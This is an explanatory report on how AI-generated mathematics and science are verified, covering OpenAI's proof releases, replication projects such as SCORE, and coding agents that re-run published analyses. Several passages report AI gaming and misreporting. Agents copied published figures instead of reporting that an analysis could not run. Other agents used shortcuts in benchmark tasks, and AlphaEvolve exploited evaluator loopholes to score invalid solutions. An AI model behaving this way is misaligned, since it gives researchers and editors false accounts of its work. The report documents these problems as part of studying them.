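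*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier OpenAI release, had drawn a similar complaint about citation. One of its ten results improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. According to Scientific American, the proof relied on an argument that it presented as new but that had appeared in a 2016 paper by a mathematician named Miller and a co-author. Miller regards this as plagiarism. A kernel cannot detect this kind of fault, because a proof's validity does not depend on who thought of it first.

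OpenAI responded to the declaration by contacting mathematicians about an advisory panel, which became the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that its nine members take no money and may speak freely in public, except about confidential matters. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides their technical support. Hairer, a Fields medallist, admits that companies can ignore the group and will try to use its statements for publicity. He joined because he thinks mathematicians who refuse to say how companies could do better can hardly complain afterwards. Jerome Buzzi, replying to his post, doubted the point of advising companies that could easily have hired mathematicians if they had wanted to meet academic standards.

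AGMAI published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September 2026, after more than 600 people had answered its survey. The group first asks labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use, and asks those that continue to release significant results as soon as possible. If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the group considers the usual route of preprint, peer review and talks enough. Otherwise, it says, the lab has further duties, including funding the work needed to understand the result without directing that work.

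OpenAI consulted the group on the October release and said it had followed the group's guidelines. The table compares some of the recommendations with what the company did, according to Engadget, The Free Press Journal, IBTimes Australia and Infobae.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Neither |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Published summaries for 10 of the 372 families |
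| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave one average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| State how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the total number of problems posed, roughly 4,000 |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Formalised 300 of 719 main results and warned about the rest |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used GitHub while looking for a community-run alternative |
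| Pay for work on human understanding | Promised workshops and conferences, without dates |

The number of failures matters because a model that cannot solve a problem may still write a convincing false proof. Suppose that 1% of failed attempts produce a flawed manuscript that gets past the company's own checks. The collection would then contain about 36 flawed manuscripts if the model failed on 3,600 problems, but only about four if it failed on 400. Readers at least know from OpenAI's total that the first case is closer to the truth. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved problems themselves, so that others can judge how hard they were.

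It is also unclear who chose the problems. Some of the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with them, because they doubt anyone at OpenAI would have. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, the success rate is weak evidence of how the model would do on questions that other people consider important, because a model that sets its own questions can pick ones it can answer.

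Without the prompts or the model, nobody can confirm that a single agent found these proofs with a single prompt. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified. The claim affects what other mathematicians can expect from such a model and what using it would cost them, but not whether a formalised theorem is true.

AGMAI did not endorse the results. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group called publication a first step towards human understanding.

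### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced a further result, that Yang–Mills theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object, but did not publish the proof. Physicists use the theory's equations to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem asks for a proof both that the theory exists and that it has a "mass gap", which means that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI did not claim to have proved the mass gap. According to the announcement, which the mathematician Peter Woit quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI's models had written the proof by 9 September and the company had finished formalising it on 16 October.

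OpenAI gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) names the others as Douglas, Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, while AGMAI called for immediate release.

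On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. Its members had checked that the formal statement matched the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the manuscript, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. About two weeks later they released the manuscript and acknowledged the controversy over their secrecy, as Woit reports in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. They said they had felt responsible for checking an important claim before distributing it. That would be a good reason for the delay if OpenAI had also waited to announce the result, but the claim was in the news for a month before outsiders could examine a written argument, and for two weeks before they could examine the code.

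Woit also disputes what the theorem means. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description of the prize problem, by Jaffe and the physicist Edward Witten, excludes "weak existence" unless the author also establishes properties of the theory, such as the mass gap. Mathematicians often construct such a theory on a grid of points and then shrink the spacing to zero. A weak-existence proof shows that some selection of these approximations approaches a limit. Similarly, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... never settles down, but taking every second term gives a sequence that does, and the limit depends on which terms one picks. Such a proof may therefore leave open whether the limit is unique and how it behaves.

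Witten calls the proof a "very important milestone", though he did not say that it meets the terms of the prize. The disagreement is about whether the proof establishes the kind of existence that matters, and checking the proof with a kernel cannot settle this. Specialists will have to work out which properties of the limit the proof establishes, and they now have both the code and the text to work from. OpenAI also claimed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory of all known particles. Woit rejects this because the construction has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. He writes that the committee's own assessments of that material are still highly incomplete.

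### Writing a readable proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Work on explaining the Riemann proof is at an early stage. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has compressed the code from 17 million lines to about 76,000 and says it is still correct. At one line per second, reading the shorter version would take about 21 hours instead of more than two working years. Shorter code makes it easier to see which steps matter, but someone still has to explain why they work.

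Alpöge's note gives them a starting point. Stepanov's method uses a calculus technique that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of theta lifts, transformations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the note also lists the main steps in the order he and Claude found them, during October and November. A readable account would have to explain why the chain can replace the calculus technique and why that length is enough. Alpöge plans to write one, but specialists in the parts that Claude worked out may write one first.

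A conventional proof may also be on the way. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft, written without AI, with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced the draft publicly within hours of Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are working through the draft, which still has gaps. If Masullo can fill them, readers will have a proof whose author can answer questions about it, and that proof might also show whether the two arguments share an idea.

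### Credit for explaining

People now need much more time to understand AI-generated proofs than to produce them. If one specialist needed a month to understand and rewrite each of OpenAI's 372 families of results, the work would take 31 years. Most of it would bring little credit, because mathematics departments have mainly rewarded people for proving a theorem first. A young mathematician who spends a year explaining a machine's proof could end that year with no new work that a hiring committee would count.

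In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss what should change. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from valuing the first proof most, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little effort. The participants want departments to recognize mathematicians who turn a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics as making an important contribution. Job applicants could submit explanatory videos or statements about communication. Departments could also accept research statements that leave out future plans, presumably because nobody knows which problems will still be open. The participants want mathematicians to keep credit for partial progress even when an AI result overlaps with it, and they want some ways of contributing to remain open to people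 who do not use AI.

These proposals are not binding, and the participants concede that the changes may temporarily add to faculty workload. They could still work quickly if a few leading departments adopt them, because applicants respond to what those departments reward. But they may be hard to apply fairly, because judging which of two explanations is better requires someone to read both, whereas a committee can usually establish who proved a theorem first.

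The summit participants kept the older standard of authorship. Large teams could list who did what, as laboratory scientists do, but where roles are not clearly separate, the authors should together understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims. The report adds that neither formal nor AI-based checking replaces this responsibility. Alpöge's proof does not yet meet that standard, and neither do OpenAI's manuscripts unless someone there understands them. The participants suggest separate repositories for AI-generated results, where a proof could be public before it has an author in the traditional sense.

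## Repeating experiments: cost, time and automation

A computer can check a formal proof, but an experimental result also depends on what happened in a laboratory, clinic or survey. The most direct way to check it is replication with new data. Replication is slow, and most findings are never tested this way. AI has made reproduction, which reuses the original data, much easier, but has helped far less with replication.

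### What a replication involves

The largest recent set of replications comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme on the social and behavioural sciences funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It began in 2019, involved 865 researchers and reported its main results in April 2026, according to *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) by the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated the replications. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in the replications.

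A paper usually makes many claims, so someone first has to choose which to test. SCORE's organisers drew a random sample of 3,900 papers from 2009 to 2018 and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. For most of these, they picked a single claim, usually one backed by a statistically significant result. A result is significant if, when there is no real effect, one at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time.

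Next, the claim needs a team with the right skills, money and equipment. Most papers dropped out at this step. Teams started work on 198 of the 1,500 and finished 164.

The team asks the original authors for their materials, such as questionnaires and instructions, and adapts them where necessary. It also decides how many participants to recruit. If a paper reports a correlation of 0.25 between two measurements, a replication with about 165 participants has a 90% chance of detecting a correlation that strong. If the true correlation is only 0.10, the replication needs about 1,050 participants for the same chance. Half of the SCORE teams' replications had at least a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

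Before collecting data, each SCORE team sent its design to independent reviewers and, if one was willing, to an original author. It then registered the plan publicly so that nobody could quietly change the analysis after seeing the results.

### One result, several verdicts

Someone also has to decide what counts as a successful replication. For example, a study with the median figures from SCORE would have found a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people, and its replication would have found 0.10 among 545. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, is 0.12 to 0.37 for the original and 0.02 to 0.18 for the replication. The table applies five of SCORE's 13 rules to this example and gives the share of real papers that passed each one.

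| Rule for success | Verdict in the example | SCORE papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies' combined data show a significant effect | Success | 75% |
| The replication's result is close enough to the original's, allowing for chance error in both | Success, narrowly | 51% |
| The replication is significant in the same direction | Success | 49% |
| The replication's result lies in the original's confidence interval | Failure | 39% |
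| The original's result lies in the replication's confidence interval | Failure | 29% |

The rules give different results because some test whether an effect exists and others test whether it is as large as the original paper reported. In the example, the effect is probably real but less than half as strong as reported. The first rule is the most lenient because it counts the original result as evidence for itself. Most projects report the third.

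### What the large projects found

The Reproducibility Project in psychology, published in 2015, repeated 100 studies from three leading journals using new data. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications were about half as large on average. According to Replication Index, only 25% of the significant results in social psychology replicated.

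Its counterpart in cancer biology ran for eight years and cost about $2 million. The team, led by Timothy Errington, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers and completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. That is about $40,000 per completed experiment, though some of the money went on experiments the team had to abandon. None of the papers described its experiments in enough detail to repeat them, so the team had to ask the authors, who gave no help or never replied for about a third of the experiments. Where the original had found an effect, the replication's effect was typically 85% smaller.

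SCORE has the newest and broadest figures. Of its 164 papers, 49% replicated by the usual rule, which requires a significant effect in the same pattern as the original. Another 40% showed no significant effect when repeated, and 10% showed a significant effect in a different pattern. Of the 274 claims in those papers, counted separately, 55% replicated. Replication rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but each field had so few papers that the differences could easily be due to chance.

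Journals' preference for significant results may explain much of the shrinkage. Suppose a true correlation is 0.10 and many teams each test 206 people. A team gets a significant result only if it happens to find a correlation of about 0.14 or more. If journals publish only those results, every published figure is too high, and the average is about 0.18. A careful replication would find about 0.10, even though nobody had made a mistake. On these figures, this selection alone would produce about half of the drop that SCORE found.

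*Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, a reply to SCORE, argues that nobody can call a replication rate low without first saying what rate would be acceptable. Tyner and colleagues also say that the best rate is unknown, and that a field exploring unlikely ideas should expect many false leads. The objection matters less to a reader who wants to rely on one particular finding, because a rate of about half means that a significant result in a good journal is far from settled.

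### Machine-made confidence scores

DARPA wanted a cheaper way to judge claims than repeating the studies behind them, so its SCORE programme asked people and machines to predict which claims would replicate. People using structured discussions or prediction markets were right 76% to 78% of the time on the best measures. According to *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, three AI systems modestly matched the pattern of human judgements but could not tell replicable claims from the others.

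The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition in three rounds. Each team estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that each claim would replicate. The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it fails. A prediction of 0.8 has a squared gap of 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a team with no information that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

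No team beat 0.25 in the first round. All 15 teams in the second round did, after training on the first round's outcomes, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* also reports how likely a model is to score a randomly chosen claim that replicated above one that did not. The median rose from 53% in the first round, barely better than a coin toss, to 66% in the second.

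In the third round, only 8 of the 15 teams beat 0.25, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. Among the fifth of claims that the teams' best models rated highest, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of the lowest-rated fifth. In the second round those figures were 78% and 33%. Chance may have played a part in the drop, since the test had only 41 claims. The claims also came from a different project, on health behaviour, and fewer of them replicated than in earlier rounds, so models that had learned from the earlier outcomes may have overestimated the chances of replication.

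The scores could help an editor decide what to look at first, but they cannot replace replication, because four in ten of the top-rated claims failed. The organisers will not consider the approach viable until models consistently score below 0.20. AI-written papers could make the task harder, because a model trained on human papers from the 2010s may misjudge papers written very differently or by AI.

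### Agents that re-run published analyses

Reproducing a result requires only the original data, the code and a computer, so it is well suited to an AI agent. It still takes work, because the code may point to a folder on the author's laptop or need an old version of a package that no longer installs.

In *CORE-Bench* (2024), Siegel and colleagues built a benchmark from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. Their agent solved 60% of the easiest tasks. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues report in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) that it solved 19% at the hardest level, where it had only the data, the code and a short guide. By 2025 the best score at that level was 51%.

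In 2026 agents more or less reached the benchmark's maximum score. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that 15 of its hardest tasks contained errors and 20 allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an old output file. They corrected or removed these tasks and added new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and several others scored 97%. Agents also scored between 84% and 100% on 19 tasks that came mostly from fields the original benchmark had left out.

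A score measures the whole agent, including its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks with one scaffold and 95% with another. Agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired the original code, compared with 68% when they gave up and rewrote it from scratch.

Five of the agents reported an average confidence of 32% in their answers, although 93% of the answers were right. Their confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a person looking for the wrong 7% can't use it to decide which answers to check.

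PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, set agents the harder task of writing the code for machine learning papers themselves. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the best agent scored 27%, compared with 41% for human experts.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tried something similar with 48 papers in economics and political science. One model extracted each paper's description of its methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables. An agent then tried to fill in the tables using only that description and the data. Among the coefficients they produced, the three best agents got the direction of the effect right 85% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". Even the best agent reproduced the numbers almost perfectly in only about a quarter of the tables.

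Many of the mismatches came from the papers. One paper never said that its data used the number 200 for Democrats, and an agent assumed the number was 100. A human reader without the code would have had the same problem. An author could use such an agent before submission to find gaps in a methods section. However, people who checked the system's explanations of what had gone wrong confirmed only 33 of 49.

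### Trials on journal articles

Benchmark scores do not always carry over to new material. Alizadeh and colleagues gave two coding agents the data and code of 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, after running the code three times to make sure it gave the same answers. Anthropic's Claude Code fully reproduced 78% of the papers and OpenAI's Codex 36%. Codex often stopped at missing packages or file paths, although the model it used, GPT-5.3-Codex, had reached 97% on the corrected CORE-Bench in the other team's tests.

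Agents can also confirm a result that they never reproduced. The trial included ten results that nobody could reproduce because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised all ten when they had only the files. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these results fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to copy the published number instead of reporting that the analysis could not run. Kohler and colleagues saw the same behaviour in early versions of their system, so they hid the results from it. Editors who use an agent as a check should also hide the published results.

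Agents are more reliable when the papers are similar. *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) applied an AI workflow to 92 studies that used one common statistical method. The workflow succeeded from start to finish on 87% of them, and on every paper whose data and code were accessible.

Human teams have not always benefited from AI. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues compared researchers who worked without AI, with its help, or only as its light supervisors. The 2025 working paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, describes 288 researchers in 103 randomly assigned teams. Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced results about equally often, and human-only teams did so 57 percentage points more often than AI-led teams. Human-only teams also found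 0.7 more major errors per team than AI-assisted teams. In the published article, AI working autonomously reproduced 37% of results, which Brodeur and colleagues think could still be useful where no human would otherwise check.

The study used general-purpose language models from 2025 or earlier, so it probably understates what agents can do now. The missed errors are more worrying, because they may have had less to do with the model than with the people, who perhaps looked less closely once a machine was helping, and newer agents would not necessarily fix that.

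### Cost per paper

The computing needed for an AI agent to try to reproduce a paper's results is cheap. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), running an agent on 45 papers cost about $4 (roughly 10 cents a paper) with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and about $120 (roughly $2.70 a paper) with its o3, though some larger models cost more. Most attempts with each of these two models failed. One agent reproduced 16 papers for $73, or about $4.60 for each success.

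People cost far more. Nadgir and colleagues had five researchers reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, half of them with an agent. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true gap is probably larger, because five of the unassisted sessions reached the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did everything after the initial setup. The five researchers also co-wrote the study. They did not check whether the final answers were right, so the experiment measured speed but not accuracy.

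At the $69 an hour that Aczel and colleagues used to value American referees' time, a two-hour reproduction costs $138. With an agent, the same job would take about 57 minutes and cost about $65 plus computing, mostly for the time of the person watching. Running the agent unsupervised would leave only the cost of computing, but somebody would have to accept its mistakes.

### What automation cannot reach

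Reproduction depends on authors sharing their files. SCORE found data for just 24% of the 600 papers it assessed, so even a perfect AI agent would have left about three quarters of them unchecked. Human teams at least approximately reproduced 74% of the 143 papers they tested. They succeeded with 91% of papers when authors had shared both data and code, and with 38% when the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Many journals have tightened their rules on sharing since 2018, so newer papers should have data available more often.

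Agents can do part of a replication when suitable new data already exist. Of SCORE's 164 papers, 66 were replicated with existing data that the original studies had not used. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on finding new data and using them to check the original hypothesis. The other 98 SCORE papers were replicated with freshly collected data, most often in psychology and business research, and a language model cannot stand in for the participants.

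Laboratory experiments are also hard to repeat because much of the skill involved is never written down. A technician may know, for example, how hard to shake a tube or which batch of cells causes problems. In the cancer project, specialists reviewed the protocols in advance, but two thirds still needed changes once laboratory work had begun. Robot laboratories may help because they log what they do, but they cannot recover what a human team failed to record ten years earlier.

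Checking the numbers also doesn't test the study's design. Suppose researchers survey children, find that those who own more books read better, and conclude that giving children books improves their reading. An agent could reproduce the analysis exactly, and ten new surveys could find the same correlation, yet the conclusion could still be false because richer parents buy more books and also pay for tutors.

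Results also depend on the choice of analysis. SCORE had at least five independent analysts reanalyse the data from each of 100 papers, using whatever methods they thought best. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the original result, though 74% reached the same conclusion. An agent that re-runs the original code doesn't test these alternatives. It could try many of them cheaply, but Alizadeh and colleagues also found that subtle changes to the prompt could lead agents to search for an analysis that confirmed the published result.

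### When conditions have changed

Researchers whose findings fail to replicate often reply that the new study tested something different. Tyner and colleagues show how this can happen by imagining a repeat of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as an example. A new team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which of Obama's characteristics mattered to the claim, and a wrong guess could make a true finding appear to fail.

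SCORE's reviews reduced this risk, since some original authors could object to a design before anyone knew the result. The overall pattern also counts against changed conditions as a general explanation. If changes in conditions affected results at random, some effects would grow and others would shrink, but the replication found a smaller effect in 80% of the papers. Publishing only significant results would produce a drop like that even if conditions stayed the same.

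A defender can answer that the original researchers had tuned their materials to their own participants, so almost any change would weaken the effect. This is plausible for some psychology experiments, and a team can test it by running the original and updated versions side by side, with enough participants in each to detect a difference. If only the original version works, the finding is real but narrower than the paper claimed, which matters to a doctor or official who wants to apply it elsewhere. If neither works, the changed materials are not the explanation, although today's participants may differ from those in the first study.

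## Which fields can check AI results cheaply

Repeating a cancer experiment cost about $40,000 in the replication project described above, while a computer can check a formal proof in minutes. A field's chance of keeping up with AI depends largely on how easily it can check results. An easy check costs little, gives an answer quickly, and has a clear test of success, so that two people who run it reach the same verdict. It would also expose a mistake or a lie, so nobody has to trust whoever produced the result.

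The table gives rough ratings for a typical result in each field.

| Field | Clear test | Low cost | Short wait | No trust needed | Example of cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three minutes for the fastest check of the Riemann proof |
| Algorithms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few dollars of model use to beat one published bound |
| Protein structures | Yes | No | No | Yes | Months or years to determine a new structure |
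| Machine learning | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Six days per AI-run study, plus days of expert grading |
| Materials | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | A week in a furnace for one sample |
| Laboratory biology | Partly | No | No | Partly | About $40,000 for one repeated cancer experiment |
| Medicine | Yes | No | No | Partly | About ten years and billions of dollars for one drug |
| Long-range climate | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | 30 years for one new 30-year average |
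| Macroeconomics | No | Yes | No | Yes | Ten years for one ten-year forecast |
| History | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No set time, as the deciding document may never turn up |

### Algorithms that a computer can score

AlphaEvolve, the DeepMind system that generates new programs from high-scoring ones, works only if someone supplies an evaluator, code that runs and scores each candidate. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 mathematical problems. Each candidate was usually a search program with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it could. One slow call to a language model could therefore produce a program that searched through millions of objects using little compute.

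One of the problems asks for the largest constant *C* such that every non-negative function *f* satisfies

max ∫ *f*(*t* − *x*) *f*(*x*) d*x* ≥ *C* (∫ *f*(*x*) d*x*)²

where the maximum is over *t* between −1/2 and 1/2, and the integral on the right runs from −1/4 to 1/4. Any single function puts a ceiling on *C*, because *C* cannot exceed the left side divided by the squared integral. One simple function gives a ceiling of π/2, or about 1.571, and the best published ceiling was 1.50992. AlphaEvolve beat that for a few dollars of model use. Anyone who has the function can compute the ratio without knowing how the system found it.

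The evaluator cannot determine how much lower the upper bound on *C* could go. That requires a proof covering every possible function, and the best proof so far shows only that *C* is at least 1.28.

Matrix multiplication is just as easy to check. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. Its method for two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice. Anyone can confirm that the method works by expanding its formulas.

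A poorly written evaluator can give high scores to invalid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve score well by exploiting loopholes. For example, when the code tested only at sample points that a function was never negative, the function could dip below zero between them. Setting up a problem took them up to a few hours on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system, describes experts spending many months discovering the constraints and scores that led to valid solutions. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve's kind of search works only in fields that have an evaluator.

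### Protein structures

Biologists can test a predicted protein shape by comparing it with one measured in the laboratory, often by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein. In a long-running contest called CASP, organisers give teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes have been measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answer. AlphaFold demonstrated its accuracy in this contest. Testing a prediction for a protein that nobody has measured can take months or years of laboratory work.

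AlphaFold makes up for some of this by scoring its confidence in each part of a structure. Google DeepMind's essay says researchers value the program partly because they can use the scores to decide when to turn to other methods. Researchers can place some trust in the scores only because they can compare them with thousands of measured structures and see whether high confidence goes with small errors. When coding agents reproduced published analyses, the confidence they reported was not a reliable guide to their accuracy, and DeepMind says that producing reliable confidence estimates for open-ended scientific reasoning is still an unsolved problem.

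### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reports that a robot laboratory at Berkeley, the A-Lab, made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days. Calculations had predicted that all 58 would be stable or nearly stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces, ground up the products and measured them by X-ray diffraction. Each crystal structure scatters X-rays into its own pattern of lines, so other software compared the measured patterns with the expected ones. When the target compound made up less than half of the product, an algorithm suggested another recipe.

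Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They judged that about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and that other chemists had already reported most of the rest. The calculations give each element its own positions in the crystal. In a real sample, two similar elements may share positions at random, which removes some faint lines from the diffraction pattern. A sample without those lines is not the predicted material.

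In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues accepted part of this. They removed one compound that had been in the software's training data, leaving 40 claimed successes. A manual re-analysis confirmed 36 of these and found four inconclusive. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They still count partly disordered versions as successes, because their calculations cannot represent atoms that share a position.

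The A-Lab made most of its targets, but the stronger claim of discovery failed. Outsiders could find the problem because they had the diffraction data. The experiments took 17 days, but settling the dispute took about two years.

In a later test with a stricter standard, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*). They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc and heated some samples at 1,000 °C for a week. Three targets each formed a previously unreported ordered structure that at least one database had predicted. Ten formed disordered versions, eleven separated into other compounds, and the rest had mixed or unclear outcomes.

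Even checking whether the targets were new took extra work. The team learned that three were known compounds only after making them, when it searched the literature more thoroughly. One database had labelled one of the three "theoretical", although another listed it as real.

A quick filter could have saved some of the effort. A model that estimates the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone put it at about 20% for the three new compounds and above 50% for nine of the ten disordered ones. It would not have flagged most of the targets that separated into other compounds.

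### From liver cells to patients

Gary Peltz of Stanford University used DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Peltz picked two candidates himself. Co-Scientist generated hypotheses about proteins that change how cells read their DNA, and experts selected three top-ranked ones with matching drugs. The test used organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Neither of Peltz's picks worked. Gottweis and colleagues report that two of the drugs matched to Co-Scientist's hypotheses reduced the scarring without harming the cells and also promoted regeneration.

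This comparison is too small to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. If two of the five drugs work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the two drugs worked at all. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* describes tests of 25 drugs. Five showed a significant effect, and researchers already knew about the effect of three of those.

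Organoids provide a fairly clear test that can screen many drugs, but the same paper attributes the shortage of treatments to poor animal and laboratory models. Nobody knows yet whether success in organoids carries over to patients. Vorinostat, one of the two drugs, is already approved in the US for treating a cancer, which should shorten the safety work, but patients with a slow liver disease may refuse side effects that cancer patients accept.

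Testing a drug in people usually takes three phases: a small trial for safety, a larger one for dose and early signs of benefit, and a comparison big enough to show whether the drug works. The last trial must be larger when the expected benefit is smaller. Suppose 10% of patients die within a year on the usual treatment, and a new drug lowers this to 8%. A trial needs about 4,300 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If hospitals enrol 300 patients a month, recruitment takes 29 months and the last patient needs another 12 months of follow-up, so the trial takes almost three and a half years.

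AI could shorten the trial to a little over two years if it helped hospitals find patients twice as fast, but it couldn't shorten the year of follow-up.

### Fields with few experiments

Economists have no second economy without AI for comparison, so they cannot measure small effects of AI on GDP precisely. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in an economics chapter also called *AI in Science*, contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add at most 0.90% to GDP over ten years with a thought experiment by Chad Jones in which growth speeds up to perhaps 10% a year. At 10% a year, output would be 2.6 times as large after a decade, so economists could use ten years of data to tell the two apart. They could not tell a 0.9% gain from a 2% gain, because recessions, wars and new policies move GDP by more than the difference.

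Long-range climate science has a clearer quantity to measure, but its predictions take decades to check. A forecaster who predicts the weather ten days ahead can collect 36 separate tests a year, while testing a prediction of the average temperature over 30 years takes 30 years. Climate scientists therefore start their models in the past and compare the results with what happened next. This is a useful check, but the people who build the models already know what happened and may have adjusted the models to match. The same problem applies to an AI model trained on those records.

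Historians can easily check whether a letter exists, what it says and sometimes how old the paper is. AI tools can do much of this work if archives have scanned their collections. No test can settle why an empire collapsed, so experts have to read a plausible AI-written explanation and argue over whether it is better than the others.

### Running code and doing good research

Machine learning seems easy to check because its experiments run on computers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how far this is true in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one question per agent, and asked one of the original paper's authors to grade each result. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when new data differ from a model's training data. Each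 agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People only fixed a bug in the agent software, handled credentials and other logistics, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 colleagues who had predicted the outcome expected the agents to get stuck in errors.

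The graders nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas similar to the original authors', then dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found that they failed and concluded that no useful signal of that kind existed, which one grader called "a huge leap". Its code may have been correct, but a few failed signals were not enough to support that conclusion.

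The agents' own AI reviewing tool never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults that the human graders later found, mixed in with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Since both papers were bad, the test cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

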